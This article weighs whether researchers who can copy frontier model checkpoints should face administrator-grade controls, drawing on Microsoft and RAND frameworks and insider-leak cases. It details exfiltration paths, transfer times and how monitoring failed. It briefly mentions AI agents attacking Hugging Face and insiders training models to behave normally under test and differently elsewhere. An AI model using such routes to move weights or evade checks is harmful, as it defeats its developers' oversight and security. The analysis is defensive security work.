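# Whether AI Researchers Who Can Copy Frontier Model Checkpoints Should Face Administrator-Grade Security Controls

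## What are administrator-grade controls, and why might they apply to researchers?

Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, store each model as a set of files. The files contain the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Research scientists and machine-learning engineers routinely load, save and copy these files. Some security specialists argue that researchers therefore have the same practical power to leak a model as system administrators, who configure the machines and decide who may use them, and should work under the same controls. Others reply that the controls would slow research, damage its culture and miss the real risk.

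Two employees at an AI laboratory could have access to the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, while only one works under controls designed to prevent theft or misuse of that access. For example, an infrastructure administrator might manage the computer cluster on which the company trains its models. To change anything there, the administrator signs in with an account used only for that purpose, on a computer with no email or general web browsing, and requests a permission that a colleague must approve and that expires the same afternoon. Software records the session. Meanwhile, a research scientist investigating why an unreleased model has become worse at arithmetic works on an ordinary laptop, with email and a web browser open. The scientist types one command to start a job on the cluster that reads the checkpoint. With another line or two, the job would also save a copy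 somewhere else.

The administrator's half of this picture follows a sequence that Microsoft, whose products run the identity systems of many large organisations, gives as typical. A dedicated administrative identity signs in from a hardened machine, activates a role for a limited time, opens a specific administrative interface and performs the action. Put together with the approval and logging that usually go with it, this makes up the bundle of administrator-grade controls:

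- A privileged access workstation: a locked-down computer for sensitive work only.
- Restricted browsing: a short list of approved sites, and no general use of the web.
- Just-in-time access: permission for a stated task and a short time, which the system then removes automatically.
- Two-person authorization: a second person's approval before a sensitive action.
- Detailed monitoring: a record of what the account does, which security staff watch for anything unusual.

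Like Microsoft, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security combines several controls in its guidance on administrative accounts, including separate workstations, two-person integrity, dual authorization and logging.

Administrator-grade controls address both insiders who misuse their legitimate access and insiders whose access someone else misuses. A researcher might deliberately copy a checkpoint, or might open a malicious attachment that gives an outsider control of their laptop. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* explains that an attacker who controls a device can impersonate its user or steal the user's credentials, so no session can be safer than the device it starts from. If the researcher's account can already read the checkpoint, the attacker doesn't need any further privileges.

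### Weights, checkpoints and why nobody can take a copy back

A language model consists of an architecture, which is its structure, and weights, which are the values it learns in training. During a long training run, the team saves the weights in files called checkpoints so that a hardware failure does not destroy the work and researchers can test, compare or resume from earlier versions. Raw checkpoint access is permission to read these files, and therefore to copy them. Someone who only has permission to query the model can send and receive text but cannot read the weights.

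The best-known case for guarding weights above a laboratory's other secrets is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. Weights are the product of the data, algorithmic improvements and computing power that make a model expensive to develop. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids these expenses and needs only the architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens before spending what GPT-4 cost to train. These figures are from 2024 and today's will differ, but the gap is so wide that the argument does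 not depend on the exact numbers.

Checkpoint theft is also permanent. A company can change a stolen password or rebuild a compromised server, but it can't revoke a copied checkpoint. Whoever holds the copy can run it on private hardware, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and can pass it on. RAND wrote that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. It added that once a model is public, securing any particular copy of it has no further value. Controls on checkpoints therefore have to work before the copy leaves, since detecting the theft afterwards mainly helps identify who did it.

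The size of model weights helps defenders. RAND described frontier models as reaching terabytes and expected them to grow, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or block, for instance with an egress limit (a cap on how much data can leave a protected system in a given time). Other laboratory secrets are much smaller, and an engineer can carry an architecture out of the building in memory. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended RAND's approach to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It observed that some of these can pass to an outsider through a brief conversation or a glimpsed screen, and concluded that cyber controls alone cannot protect such knowledge. A locked-down workstation therefore protects checkpoints much better than it protects ideas, and the same researcher usually has access to both.

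### From tier zero to Microsoft's three levels

Microsoft built its older tier model to rank access on company networks that ran on Active Directory, its directory of users, computers and permissions. Tier zero held the systems and accounts whose compromise would give control of everything else, above all the directory itself. Tier one held servers and business applications, and tier two held ordinary users and their machines. The model was meant to stop an attacker who had compromised something in a less privileged tier from reaching a more privileged one.

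Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* replaced the tiers with "planes". Tier zero expanded into the control plane, which covers every system that controls who can access what. Tier one split into a management plane, for running infrastructure across the company, and a data and workload plane, for individual applications and their data. Microsoft gave two reasons for the split that bear directly on researchers. It wanted to protect administrative roles with high business value but limited technical control, and to suit developers better than a scheme built around traditional infrastructure jobs.

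Checkpoints fall fairly clearly in the data and workload plane, where Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* puts "models, and intellectual property." Microsoft calls this plane the primary objective of most attacks because it holds the business value. But it reserves the strongest protections for the control plane, because an attacker who captures that plane can usually reach the others through it. Microsoft wrote this for companies in general, and few of them keep so much of their value in a single set of files that one employee's job can read in full. At an AI laboratory, ranking systems by control therefore gives a different order from ranking them by value.

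Official definitions also differ on whether privilege requires control over a system or only a high level of access. *Privileged User Access*, from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, defines privileged access largely by control: the ability to change key configurations, see audit information or get around security measures. The GCSB's *Privileged Access Management* describes a privileged account more broadly, as one with high levels of access to "systems, devices and data". Microsoft's *Securing privileged access* counts both IT administrators and others with access to business-critical assets as privileged users. A scientist who can read a checkpoint but cannot change permissions is privileged under the GCSB's broader definition but probably not under its narrower one.

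Alongside the planes, Microsoft sorts protection into three levels, and the middle one matters a good deal to the argument about researchers.

| Level | Who it is for | What the computer allows | Just-in-time access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | All users, "general developers" among them | Email, browsing and software of the user's choice | Not among the listed controls |
| Specialized | Sensitive users in roles with high business impact | Email and browsing; only approved software; no local administrator rights | Optional |
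| Privileged | Administrators of the control plane or of the whole organisation; other high-impact accounts where the company so decides | Sensitive work only; no email or general browsing; approved sites only | Required |

The purposes come from Microsoft's planning guide for privileged access, and the rules for computers come from its device guidance. Microsoft's *Privileged access* page on accounts also says that specialized users get extra monitoring and that security staff handle their alerts first. The just-in-time column follows Microsoft's *Privileged access* page on interfaces.

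Microsoft's specialized level covers only some developers. Its device guidance places "general developers" at the enterprise level, where users can run any application and visit any site. People qualify for the specialized level based on the business impact of their role, whatever their job title, and Microsoft tells organisations to assess every new role for specialized or privileged status as they create it. An earlier version of Microsoft's cloud security benchmark, since superseded, was stricter and listed developers with administrators among the sensitive roles that need secured, isolated workstations. A researcher with raw access to an unreleased frontier model clearly fits "high business impact", so the specialized level is the natural minimum under Microsoft's scheme. A company can also go higher, since accounts other than administrators' can qualify for the privileged level if their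 compromise would do enough damage.

According to Microsoft's device guidance, specialized users do not need to modify or debug their operating system or install drivers. This is much less obvious for a machine-learning engineer than for an accountant, though an engineer who does that work on a remote cluster may not need to do it on a laptop. Microsoft's current deployment guide covers how to implement only the privileged level. Microsoft defines the middle level and sets device and account rules for it, but a laboratory that wanted to place its researchers there would have to work out more of the detail itself.

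Microsoft applies the levels to access paths as well as to people. Under its planning guide, any work that goes through a privileged path must meet the privileged standard, whoever does it. The same scientist could then read email at the enterprise level and open a checkpoint at a higher one, provided that the two activities use separate accounts and, at the privileged level, separate machines. A laboratory therefore has to decide what controls to require on the path to the checkpoint, and then how many researchers need to use that path and how often, which is more useful than asking whether a researcher is an administrator.

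### Which attackers the controls have to stop

Microsoft's levels rank roles and access paths by how much damage a compromise would do. RAND's scale, which is more common in AI policy discussions, ranks the protection of model weights by which attackers that protection can probably stop.

| RAND security level | Attacker the protection should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers working opportunistically, with moderate effort or no fixed target |
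| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as major state intelligence services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

SL3 is the first level that covers insider threats, so a laboratory that claims SL3 or above is claiming protection against its own researchers as well as outsiders. Insiders remain a concern at the higher levels because an intelligence service can recruit or coerce an employee, or secretly take over the employee's laptop.

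The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and only two experts on insider threats. It listed ways to steal weights, and *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, puts the number at 38. The experts then estimated how feasible each one would be for each class of attacker, and the published scores are rough averages of their estimates. RAND says that interviewees sometimes disagreed significantly and that the attacker classes mark thresholds along a continuum. The levels provide a useful shared vocabulary, but they do not measure how often a control has stopped a theft.

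### Three answers

The strictest position is to treat researchers with raw checkpoint access as administrators and apply the full set of controls to them, at least while they work with the weights. Its supporters argue that a stolen checkpoint does the same harm whoever's account it left through, so a researcher's access to it needs the same protection as an administrator's. The argument is weakest where it equates being able to copy the most valuable file with having an administrator's power, because an administrator can also change permissions and switch off the logs.

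A more moderate approach would put researchers at a middle level of security, like Microsoft's specialized level. They would use company-managed computers with approved software and closer monitoring, perhaps with just-in-time access to checkpoints, but would keep email and web access. This would disrupt their work less than administrator-grade controls but leave them more exposed to phishing. Microsoft identifies email and web browsing as the most common route for phishing attacks and therefore bars both from its privileged workstations, though it concedes that this is inconvenient. Whether the middle level is enough depends on what other controls would keep an attacker who hijacked a researcher's laptop from copying the checkpoint.

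The remaining option is to take raw access away from people altogether. Researchers would work through a hardened interface, software that lets them use the weights without being able to read or copy them. RAND judged that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to all of them, and it lists restrictions on permitted interfaces among its measures for SL3, the level at which insider threats first appear. Ordinary administrator security offers a precedent. Microsoft's *Establish a privileged access strategy* calls for removing unnecessary privileges and redesigning processes so that fewer accounts need them, as well as guarding the privileges that remain. But some research involves opening up the weights and changing them in ways nobody planned for, and an interface can offer only the operations its designers thought of.

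## Does a researcher who can copy a checkpoint hold the same power as an administrator?

The case for putting researchers under full administrator-grade controls rests on a claim about what their accounts can do. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. An account needs administrator-grade controls if one person who misuses it, or one attacker who takes it over, could cause a severe loss that the company can't undo.
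2. The theft of an unreleased frontier model's weights is such a loss.
3. A researcher with raw checkpoint access can carry out that theft from their own account, with no further privileges.
4. So the researcher's account needs administrator-grade controls.

The argument requires only that researchers match administrators in their ability to cause this one loss. It does not support the broader claim that a researcher is an administrator.

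Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, argued in a podcast interview that a stolen checkpoint's age hardly matters if the worry is that someone will use it to do something terrible, even if its developer has a better model a few months later (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). But equal harm doesn't necessarily justify equal controls. Some administrator controls exist because administrators can rewrite permissions, and those controls would do little on an account that can't.

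Most of the disagreement is about whether a researcher can carry out the theft alone. Nevo assumes so in his best-known calculation. If a chief executive is 98 percent confident that each of 50 employees with full read access would never steal the weights, the chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, so a theft is more likely than not. Nevo added that hundreds of people had access even at the laboratories he thought took security most seriously.

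The 98 percent figure is illustrative, and the calculation treats the 50 people as independent and covers no particular period. Even with 99.9 percent confidence in each person, the chance of at least one leak among 300 people is still about one in four. But the calculation also assumes that everyone who can read the weights and wants to steal them will succeed. Whether they would depends on how research jobs handle a checkpoint.

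### What an ordinary job does with a checkpoint

Suppose a scientist wants to fine-tune an unreleased model, which means training it a little further on new examples. The scientist submits a job, and the cluster runs it with the scientist's permissions. The storage system checks that the scientist may read the checkpoint and records the read. The job then loads the weights and spreads them over the memory of many accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, because a frontier model is too large for one. Training changes the weights, and the job writes the new values back to storage as a new checkpoint, repeatedly if the run is long.

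By the end, the company has at least one more full-size set of weights, and the scientist has done nothing unusual. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* similarly notes that researchers can't train new models unless the company puts weights on research infrastructure, which makes that infrastructure and its access credentials targets for attack.

Under RAND's security levels, a laboratory would have to move from SL2 to SL3 to make copying exceptional. At SL2, researchers may copy weights to another server to use them, which takes one line of code. RAND accepts that untracked copies may therefore exist on the internal network, provided that every copy meets the same access rules. At SL3, researchers can no longer make an additional copy for themselves. Unless the saving happens inside an approved system, each deliberate copy of the full weights needs approval from several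 people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer.

Encryption does little to change this. It protects files on disk and in transit, but Nevo said in 2024 that on almost all systems, software has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. A job that is allowed to use the weights can therefore read them. Confidential computing would close part of this gap by keeping data encrypted outside a protected area of the chip and running only approved code inside it. It was still a goal in 2026, when the industry, government and civil society experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it fourth among the field's most important priorities.

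The job also runs a lot of code that the scientist didn't write, and that code can usually read whatever the job can read. Nevo called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure", with sprawling dependencies and some components whose own documentation warns against using them in a secure environment. The account's power is therefore available to people other than the scientist. This supports the argument that the scientist's account is as powerful as an administrator's, because an administrator's account on a locked-down machine normally runs far less outside code.

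### Four powers, and who holds them

The four relevant powers are reading the weights, moving them out of the company's systems, granting access to other people, and altering the logs or the security policy. A leak requires both reading the weights and moving them out, and administrators can do several things that researchers can't. The table shows who usually holds each power at a laboratory that keeps these jobs separate. A small company may give one engineer all four, in which case that engineer holds the same power as an administrator.

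| Power | Researcher with raw checkpoint access | Cluster administrator (runs the machines) | Identity administrator (runs accounts and permissions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the weights | Yes, because the work requires it | Usually, through control of the machines or storage | Not by default, but can give an account permission |
| Move them out | Only as far as network limits allow | The same, unless the job includes changing those limits | Only through an account or system that has a way out |
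| Grant access to others | No, though a badly placed copy can have the same effect | On the machines they run | Yes; this is the job |
| Alter logs or policy | No | Often, for the machines they run | Yes for access policy; logs depend on the setup |

A researcher who can copy a checkpoint has the same power to read it as an administrator, and may even be better placed to do so. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes AccessManager, a service through which staff request roles and, where policy requires it, several people must approve. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists multi-party approval among the controls on access to unreleased weights. Under such a system, an administrator who wanted to read a checkpoint would normally need a colleague to agree, but a researcher who already holds the role would not,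 because the approval happens when the company grants access.

A researcher mostly can't grant other people access, but can widen it without any permission change, sometimes by accident, by saving a copy where more people can open it. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the ways attackers reach weights, and its SL2 measures include regular searches for copies that break the rules.

Researchers can't normally change logs or policy. RAND's SL2 already calls for append-only logs, and SL4 calls for hardware to protect them because it doesn't rely on software alone at critical points. An administrator who can change what the system records, or what triggers an alert, can remove the evidence of a theft while it is under way. Administrators can also create accounts to regain access later, and they may be able to reach every model the company has. Closing a researcher's account usually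 ends the access it gave, but it doesn't recover a stolen checkpoint.

RAND's categories offer some support for treating the two kinds of power as equivalent. RAND classes both direct access to the weights and changes to code or configuration that affect security as "sensitive interactions", and asks for the same strong authentication and recording for each. But it also distinguishes between kinds of access that are grouped together in the equivalence argument. At SL3, it would let 100 people run their own code on the weights with capped output, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 make copies.

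A researcher who can copy a checkpoint has the same power as an administrator to read the model, but generally lacks an administrator's control over permissions, logs and policy. Whether the researcher can leak the model therefore depends on the available routes for moving a copy out of the organization's systems.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A one-terabyte checkpoint contains 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second, about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, and 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, a speed that is common inside data centres. These figures assume that the transfer has the whole connection to itself, so real transfers would be slower.

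A thief may also need less than the full-size model. RAND tells defenders to assume that someone could store each weight in 4 bits and still have a model that performs decently, and that part of a model may be dangerous on its own. It advises setting limits as if the useful size were at most a tenth of the actual size, which would cut the 2.2 hours to 13 minutes.

A checkpoint's size still helps the defender when someone tries to move it out of the research environment. Inside a cluster, terabytes move between storage and accelerators all day, so one more copy attracts no attention. Large transfers out of the environment are rare because researchers mostly need to take out code, text and charts, so even 100 GB stands out. Moving 1 TB out would take more than 80 years under the personal egress limit of 1 GB a month that RAND suggests.

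The defender only gets this advantage if outbound bandwidth is capped or an alarm can cut the connection. A person on call has time to respond to a two-hour transfer but not an eighty-second one, so on a fast connection the block has to be automatic. The difference between the two kinds of account matters most here in practice, because a researcher can't exceed the bandwidth cap, while an administrator in charge of the network may be able to raise it.

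Maginative reported that OpenAI's protections for unreleased weights include private network links and restrictions on outgoing traffic. But a research cluster may still have connections to the outside. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that, immediately after its AI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, it paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. This shows that some research work had a path to the outside that OpenAI no longer trusted, though not that anyone could have sent a checkpoint out that way. A laboratory that hasn't checked its own paths can't assume that its researchers are unable to move the weights.

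### Which research tasks need the weights themselves

The equivalence argument applies only to people with raw access, so it matters how many of them need it. Nearly every task requires some software to load the weights, but far fewer require a person to read the files. However, because jobs commonly run with the permissions of whoever starts them, giving the software access usually means giving that person access too.

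| Task | What happens to the weights | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the main training run | The job rewrites all of them and saves checkpoints throughout | Control of the run; raw weights for some debugging |
| Reinforcement learning, training on scored attempts at a task | The model produces attempts, then the job updates the weights | Queries, and a way to apply updates |
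| Fine-tuning | The job updates some or all of them | A way to submit data and apply updates |
| Quantization, storing weights less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run | The job reads every weight and writes a smaller copy | Raw weights to invent a method; a fixed tool to apply one |
| Evaluation | Nothing changes | Queries, and sometimes fine-tuning |
| Interpretability, working out how a model produces its outputs | Software records activations and sometimes examines the weights | Activations for much of the work; raw weights for some |

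Activations are the intermediate values a model computes while processing an input. They change with each input while the weights stay the same, so a researcher can study many of them without opening the checkpoint.

Evaluation is the easiest work to separate from raw access to the weights, because a tester sends inputs and scores the replies, much as a customer would. Fine-tuning is nearly as easy to separate, since developers already sell it as a service to customers who never see the weights. For reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning, RAND proposes two functions. One takes in the numerical form of an input, runs the model forward and returns the result of its final layer. The other takes in the error signal at that layer and works backwards through the model, as training requires. RAND would open these functions only to trusted researchers, because an interface can leak weights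 even if nothing in it looks like a copy command.

Pretraining and quantization are harder to classify because only some of the work requires direct access to the weights. Starting and monitoring a training run doesn't require reading the checkpoint files, but finding out why a run has gone wrong may well require looking at the weights, often at short notice. A fixed tool can apply a known quantization method, but inventing a better one means trying arbitrary operations on every weight in the model.

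Interpretability causes the most argument. Some researchers say that certain kinds of work need free access to large parts of the weights, a claim Nevo described as contested. RAND acknowledged that popular debugging and interpretability software gives full weight access and so fails its SL3 conditions. That describes the tools that existed in 2024 but doesn't settle whether the research could be done without such access. A team whose methods rely on free access has good reason to doubt that a restricted tool will support its next experiment.

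The number of people who need raw access at any one time is therefore probably much smaller than the number who work on models, though outsiders can't easily check. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies report roughly how many employees and contractors can query an internal model, how many can fine-tune it and how many can reach its weights. If nearly as many people could reach the weights as could query the model, most of those with access to the weights would probably hold a power that their work doesn't require.

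### What researchers can do that administrators often can't

In the comparison so far, the researcher mostly has less power than the administrator. The comparison changes when it includes what happens to a model after someone has taken it, or what someone could do to it without taking it.

Nevo said that running a stolen checkpoint requires knowledge of its architecture and some understanding of machine learning. Researchers tend to have both. They may also know which of several hundred checkpoints is the good one, what its known faults are and how to train it further. A cluster administrator may know none of this. How much the difference matters depends on who receives the files. Nevo called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" next to the cost of producing the weights, and an intelligence service or a rival company can hire the expertise. For a thief working alone, or a criminal group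 with no specialists, the files might be useless without a researcher's help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concluded that cyber controls alone can't protect such know-how.

Researchers can also change a model without stealing it. Delaney and colleagues list malicious modification as an insider threat, along with misuse and theft. Their examples include poisoning training data, corrupting training code, and tampering with the tests or AI systems that grade a model during training. They warn that such changes could compound from one generation of models to the next and may be hard to detect. An administrator with access to storage could damage a checkpoint too, but random damage would probably show up as poor performance. Making a model behave normally in tests and differently elsewhere takes someone who understands how training shapes behaviour.

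RAND's levels offer little guidance here because RAND deliberately limited its report to the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and largely left out protecting a model's integrity. Most administrator-grade controls don't address integrity here either. A researcher on a locked-down workstation, with temporary permission and full logging, can still submit a training set with something wrong in it, and the logs will record an authorised person doing assigned work. Two-person authorization could help, but only if the second person knows enough about the research to spot the problem in the data, and that person is likely to be another researcher.

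## How have people with legitimate access lost or leaked models and lab secrets?

Eight public incidents from the past few years involve three kinds of insiders, meaning people with legitimate access to valuable files. A dishonest insider misuses access on purpose. A compromised insider is honest, but an attacker takes over their computer, account or software. A careless insider exposes something by accident. A control that stops one kind of loss may do nothing about another. For example, a locked-down computer is meant to keep attackers out, but its owner can still open every file their job allows.

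Two of the incidents happened outside AI laboratories. They involved LastPass, which makes a password manager, and PyTorch, the software library in which many researchers write their models. Both are relevant because the attacker got in through the kind of person or software that AI laboratories also depend on.

### Weights that approved recipients leaked

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed to use them only for non-commercial research. About a week later, a link to the files appeared on the message board 4chan, and copies soon spread across the internet. Meta said that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but defended the release as a balance between responsibility and openness. Nobody has publicly established who posted the files. An approved recipient most likely shared them,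 although someone could also have stolen them from a recipient.

Mistral, a French AI company, lost a model in a similar way in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a capable, unfamiliar model to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an older model. The watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a copy's origin, could help Mistral trace the files but not recover them.

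No control on Meta's or Mistral's own staff would have prevented these leaks, because both companies had already sent the files to people whose computers they didn't manage. They could have avoided the leaks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting outsiders send queries, but Meta wanted outside researchers to study and modify the models, and this would have defeated much of that purpose. The two leaks are therefore weak evidence about how laboratories should treat their own researchers, but good evidence that once many people hold copies, any one of them can leak the model.

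### Two engineers and their personal accounts

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the infrastructure that trains and runs its AI models. According to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026), he stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents and uploaded them to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a specialised network card. The department's list of what he took does not include model weights.

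Ding kept notes on his work laptop from his first day and gradually filled them with text and screenshots from Google's internal network. The Wire China reported from the trial that his lawyers described the notes he copied as personal, meant to help him retain what he had learned. Reading internal documents and taking notes on them was close to what his job required. The clearest warning sign was that he copied the notes to an account outside Google's control.

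Google was slow to detect Ding's uploads. In early December 2023 its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a personal account, and an investigator questioned him on a video call. Ding said he wasn't looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator then closed the case. By then Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages. Prosecutors later counted 2,425 of them as containing trade secrets. Three weeks after the call, Google received a tip that he had been promoting his own AI company in Beijing. Staff then checked his laptop's activity logs and found hundreds of uploads going back 19 months.

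A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The trade-secret counts stood. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day, above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on his company and on MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor that it accuses of funding the company. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US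 sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

The sentence was short partly because prosecutors could prove little about how Ding used the documents. They offered no evidence that he had given them to anyone, or had even opened them after the upload. A company that relies on prosecution to deter theft is likely to face the same difficulty, because copying is much easier to prove than what the thief meant to do with the copy.

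The case against Xuechen Li is newer, and no court has yet ruled on its central claims. Li was among the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped develop and train its model, Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his company laptop to storage he controlled. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says he admitted the copying in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present.

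Unlike Ding, Li worked on the model itself, and xAI says his job gave him access to components across its whole technology stack. Of the eight cases, his most closely matches the kind of researcher administrator-grade controls are meant to cover. The complaint lists model weights among the things xAI keeps secret, but describes the files Li allegedly took only in general terms, as confidential information and trade secrets relating to Grok. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) described the accusation as theft of the company's "entire code base". Neither account establishes that he took weights.

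xAI says that it found the copying on 11 August during a routine review of logs from its security software. That was 17 days after the files left and ten days after Li's last day at work, which is far better than Google managed with Ding but still too late to keep the files in. The software was designed to prevent copying as well as detect it, so by xAI's own account it recorded the transfer without stopping it. xAI also alleges that Li deleted logs to cover his tracks. If so, he tried to use a power that normally belongs to administrators and didn't succeed, because the company still had other records.

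A federal court in California issued a temporary restraining order against Li in September 2025. His lawyer had conceded that the court would issue one but warned that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of encouraging xAI engineers to take secrets with them. The same judge, Rita Lin, dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again in June. The Law Reporters' *US Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* reports that she did so because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything or knew that he might have. xAI has asked an appeals court to reverse the decision, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). The dismissals did not decide the claims against Li.

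Before resigning, both men allegedly moved files from a company laptop to storage the company didn't run, so stricter checks on departing staff would have come too late. Both signed statements that they had kept no confidential material. xAI's complaint lists other precautions, including background checks, security training, a recognised security standard and encrypted laptops, but none of these is designed to stop an authorised person from copying files while logged in. Blocking transfers from work machines to outside storage would probably have stopped both men.

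### Sabotage at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern who had maliciously interfered with model training in one of its research projects. It was responding to online claims that the intern had disrupted thousands of processors and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures exaggerated and said its commercial models were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, roughly $1.1 million.

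According to the accusation, the intern damaged colleagues' work from inside the training environment, and the company didn't report any theft of weights. Limits on outgoing data would not have prevented that damage. The most promising control is a permission system that stops one person's code from reaching another person's training jobs and requires a colleague to approve changes to anything shared.

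The ByteDance case shows how difficult it can be to learn the truth about sabotage. Anyone can download a leaked model and compare it with the original, but here the public has to rely on the company's account and a set of rumours, both from people with reasons to slant the story.

### Honest people whose machines or software let an attacker in

In 2022, an attacker stole a backup of LastPass customers' password vaults. According to LastPass, the attacker took over a senior engineer's home computer and used it to get into the engineer's work accounts. The engineer was one of only four people at the company with the keys needed to reach the backups. The stolen vaults were mostly encrypted, but some information, such as the addresses of websites customers used, was not.

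Of the eight cases, LastPass gives the clearest support for dedicated workstations. If the company had let those four people use their keys only from locked-down company machines, a compromised home computer would have given the attacker much less. Limiting access to four people didn't help once the attacker had found one of them. Monitoring didn't help at first either. LastPass said its alerts were on, but the attacker's use of valid credentials made the activity look like the engineer's own work.

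But the LastPass engineer ran infrastructure, a job any security team would already have classed as privileged, so the case applies to researchers only by analogy. The analogy is fairly good, because the engineer was worth attacking for access to one very valuable store of data, and a researcher with raw checkpoint access has similar access.

Over five days in December 2022, an attacker got a malicious package installed along with PyTorch's experimental "nightly" builds for Linux. The package sent login keys and other small files from users' machines to an outside server. The incident did not involve any particular employee. PyTorch's maintainers warned everyone who had installed the affected builds to remove them. The stable releases were safe.

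The package collected only small files, so it wouldn't have taken a checkpoint directly, but login keys are small and may open systems that hold much more. Anyone who installed the build on a machine with access to a research cluster might have given a stranger that access without doing anything unusual. A laboratory could probably have avoided the problem by making staff install packages from an internal store of versions it had already checked, instead of straight from the internet.

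Locking down laptops would have helped less here than at LastPass. Many researchers install PyTorch on the remote machines where their jobs run, because those machines have the accelerators. Even with every laptop locked down, the malicious package could still run on a laboratory's cluster, where the weights are stored.

### A link to too much storage

In 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published a link to an online storage account to share open-source models and training data. They meant to share one set of files, but the link gave access to the whole account, which held 38 terabytes of private data. Wiz, a cloud-security company, found the exposure in June 2023, almost three years later, and Microsoft disabled the link within two days. The exposed files included backups of two employees' workstations, which contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages.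 Microsoft said that no customer data was exposed.

The link also let visitors change and delete files, so someone who found it before Wiz did could have tampered with the models that other people were downloading.

Microsoft's researchers were allowed to publish the models, and nobody had to defeat any security to reach the data. A separate storage account for public files would have made the mistake harmless. An earlier expiry date would at least have limited the exposure, since the researchers had set the link to work until 2051. Neither fix involves the researchers' computers. The researchers could have made the same mistake on the most secure workstation available, provided that it let them publish the link.

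Even a 38-terabyte exposure is easy to miss when nobody monitors the ways data could leave. A public link left the data accessible for nearly three years, and the company learned about it from outsiders.

### Which control would have stopped each case

For each loss, the table lists the single control most likely to have prevented it and whether a privileged access workstation would have been enough without that control. These judgements are made with hindsight and assume that the company had set up the control properly. The claims about Li and the ByteDance intern are their employers' allegations.

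| Case | Who had what access | What was lost | Control most likely to have stopped it | Would a locked-down workstation have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 (probably dishonest) | Approved outside researchers held the weights | The weights, made public | Queries through Meta's servers, with no download | No |
| Mistral, 2024 (dishonest) | A customer's employee had a copy | A quantized copy of an older model | Queries through Mistral's servers | No |
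| Ding at Google, 2022–23 (dishonest) | An engineer could read internal documents about AI infrastructure | More than 2,000 pages of confidential documents | Blocking transfers to personal accounts | Yes, if the documents opened nowhere else |
| Li at xAI, 2025 (allegedly dishonest) | An engineer had access across the technology stack | Confidential files about Grok | Blocking transfers to outside storage | Yes, on the same condition |
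| ByteDance, 2024 (allegedly dishonest) | An intern could run code in the training environment | Work on a research project | Permissions that separate people's jobs | No |
| LastPass, 2022 (compromised) | One of four engineers with keys to the backups | Backups of customers' password vaults | Access only from company-managed machines | Yes |
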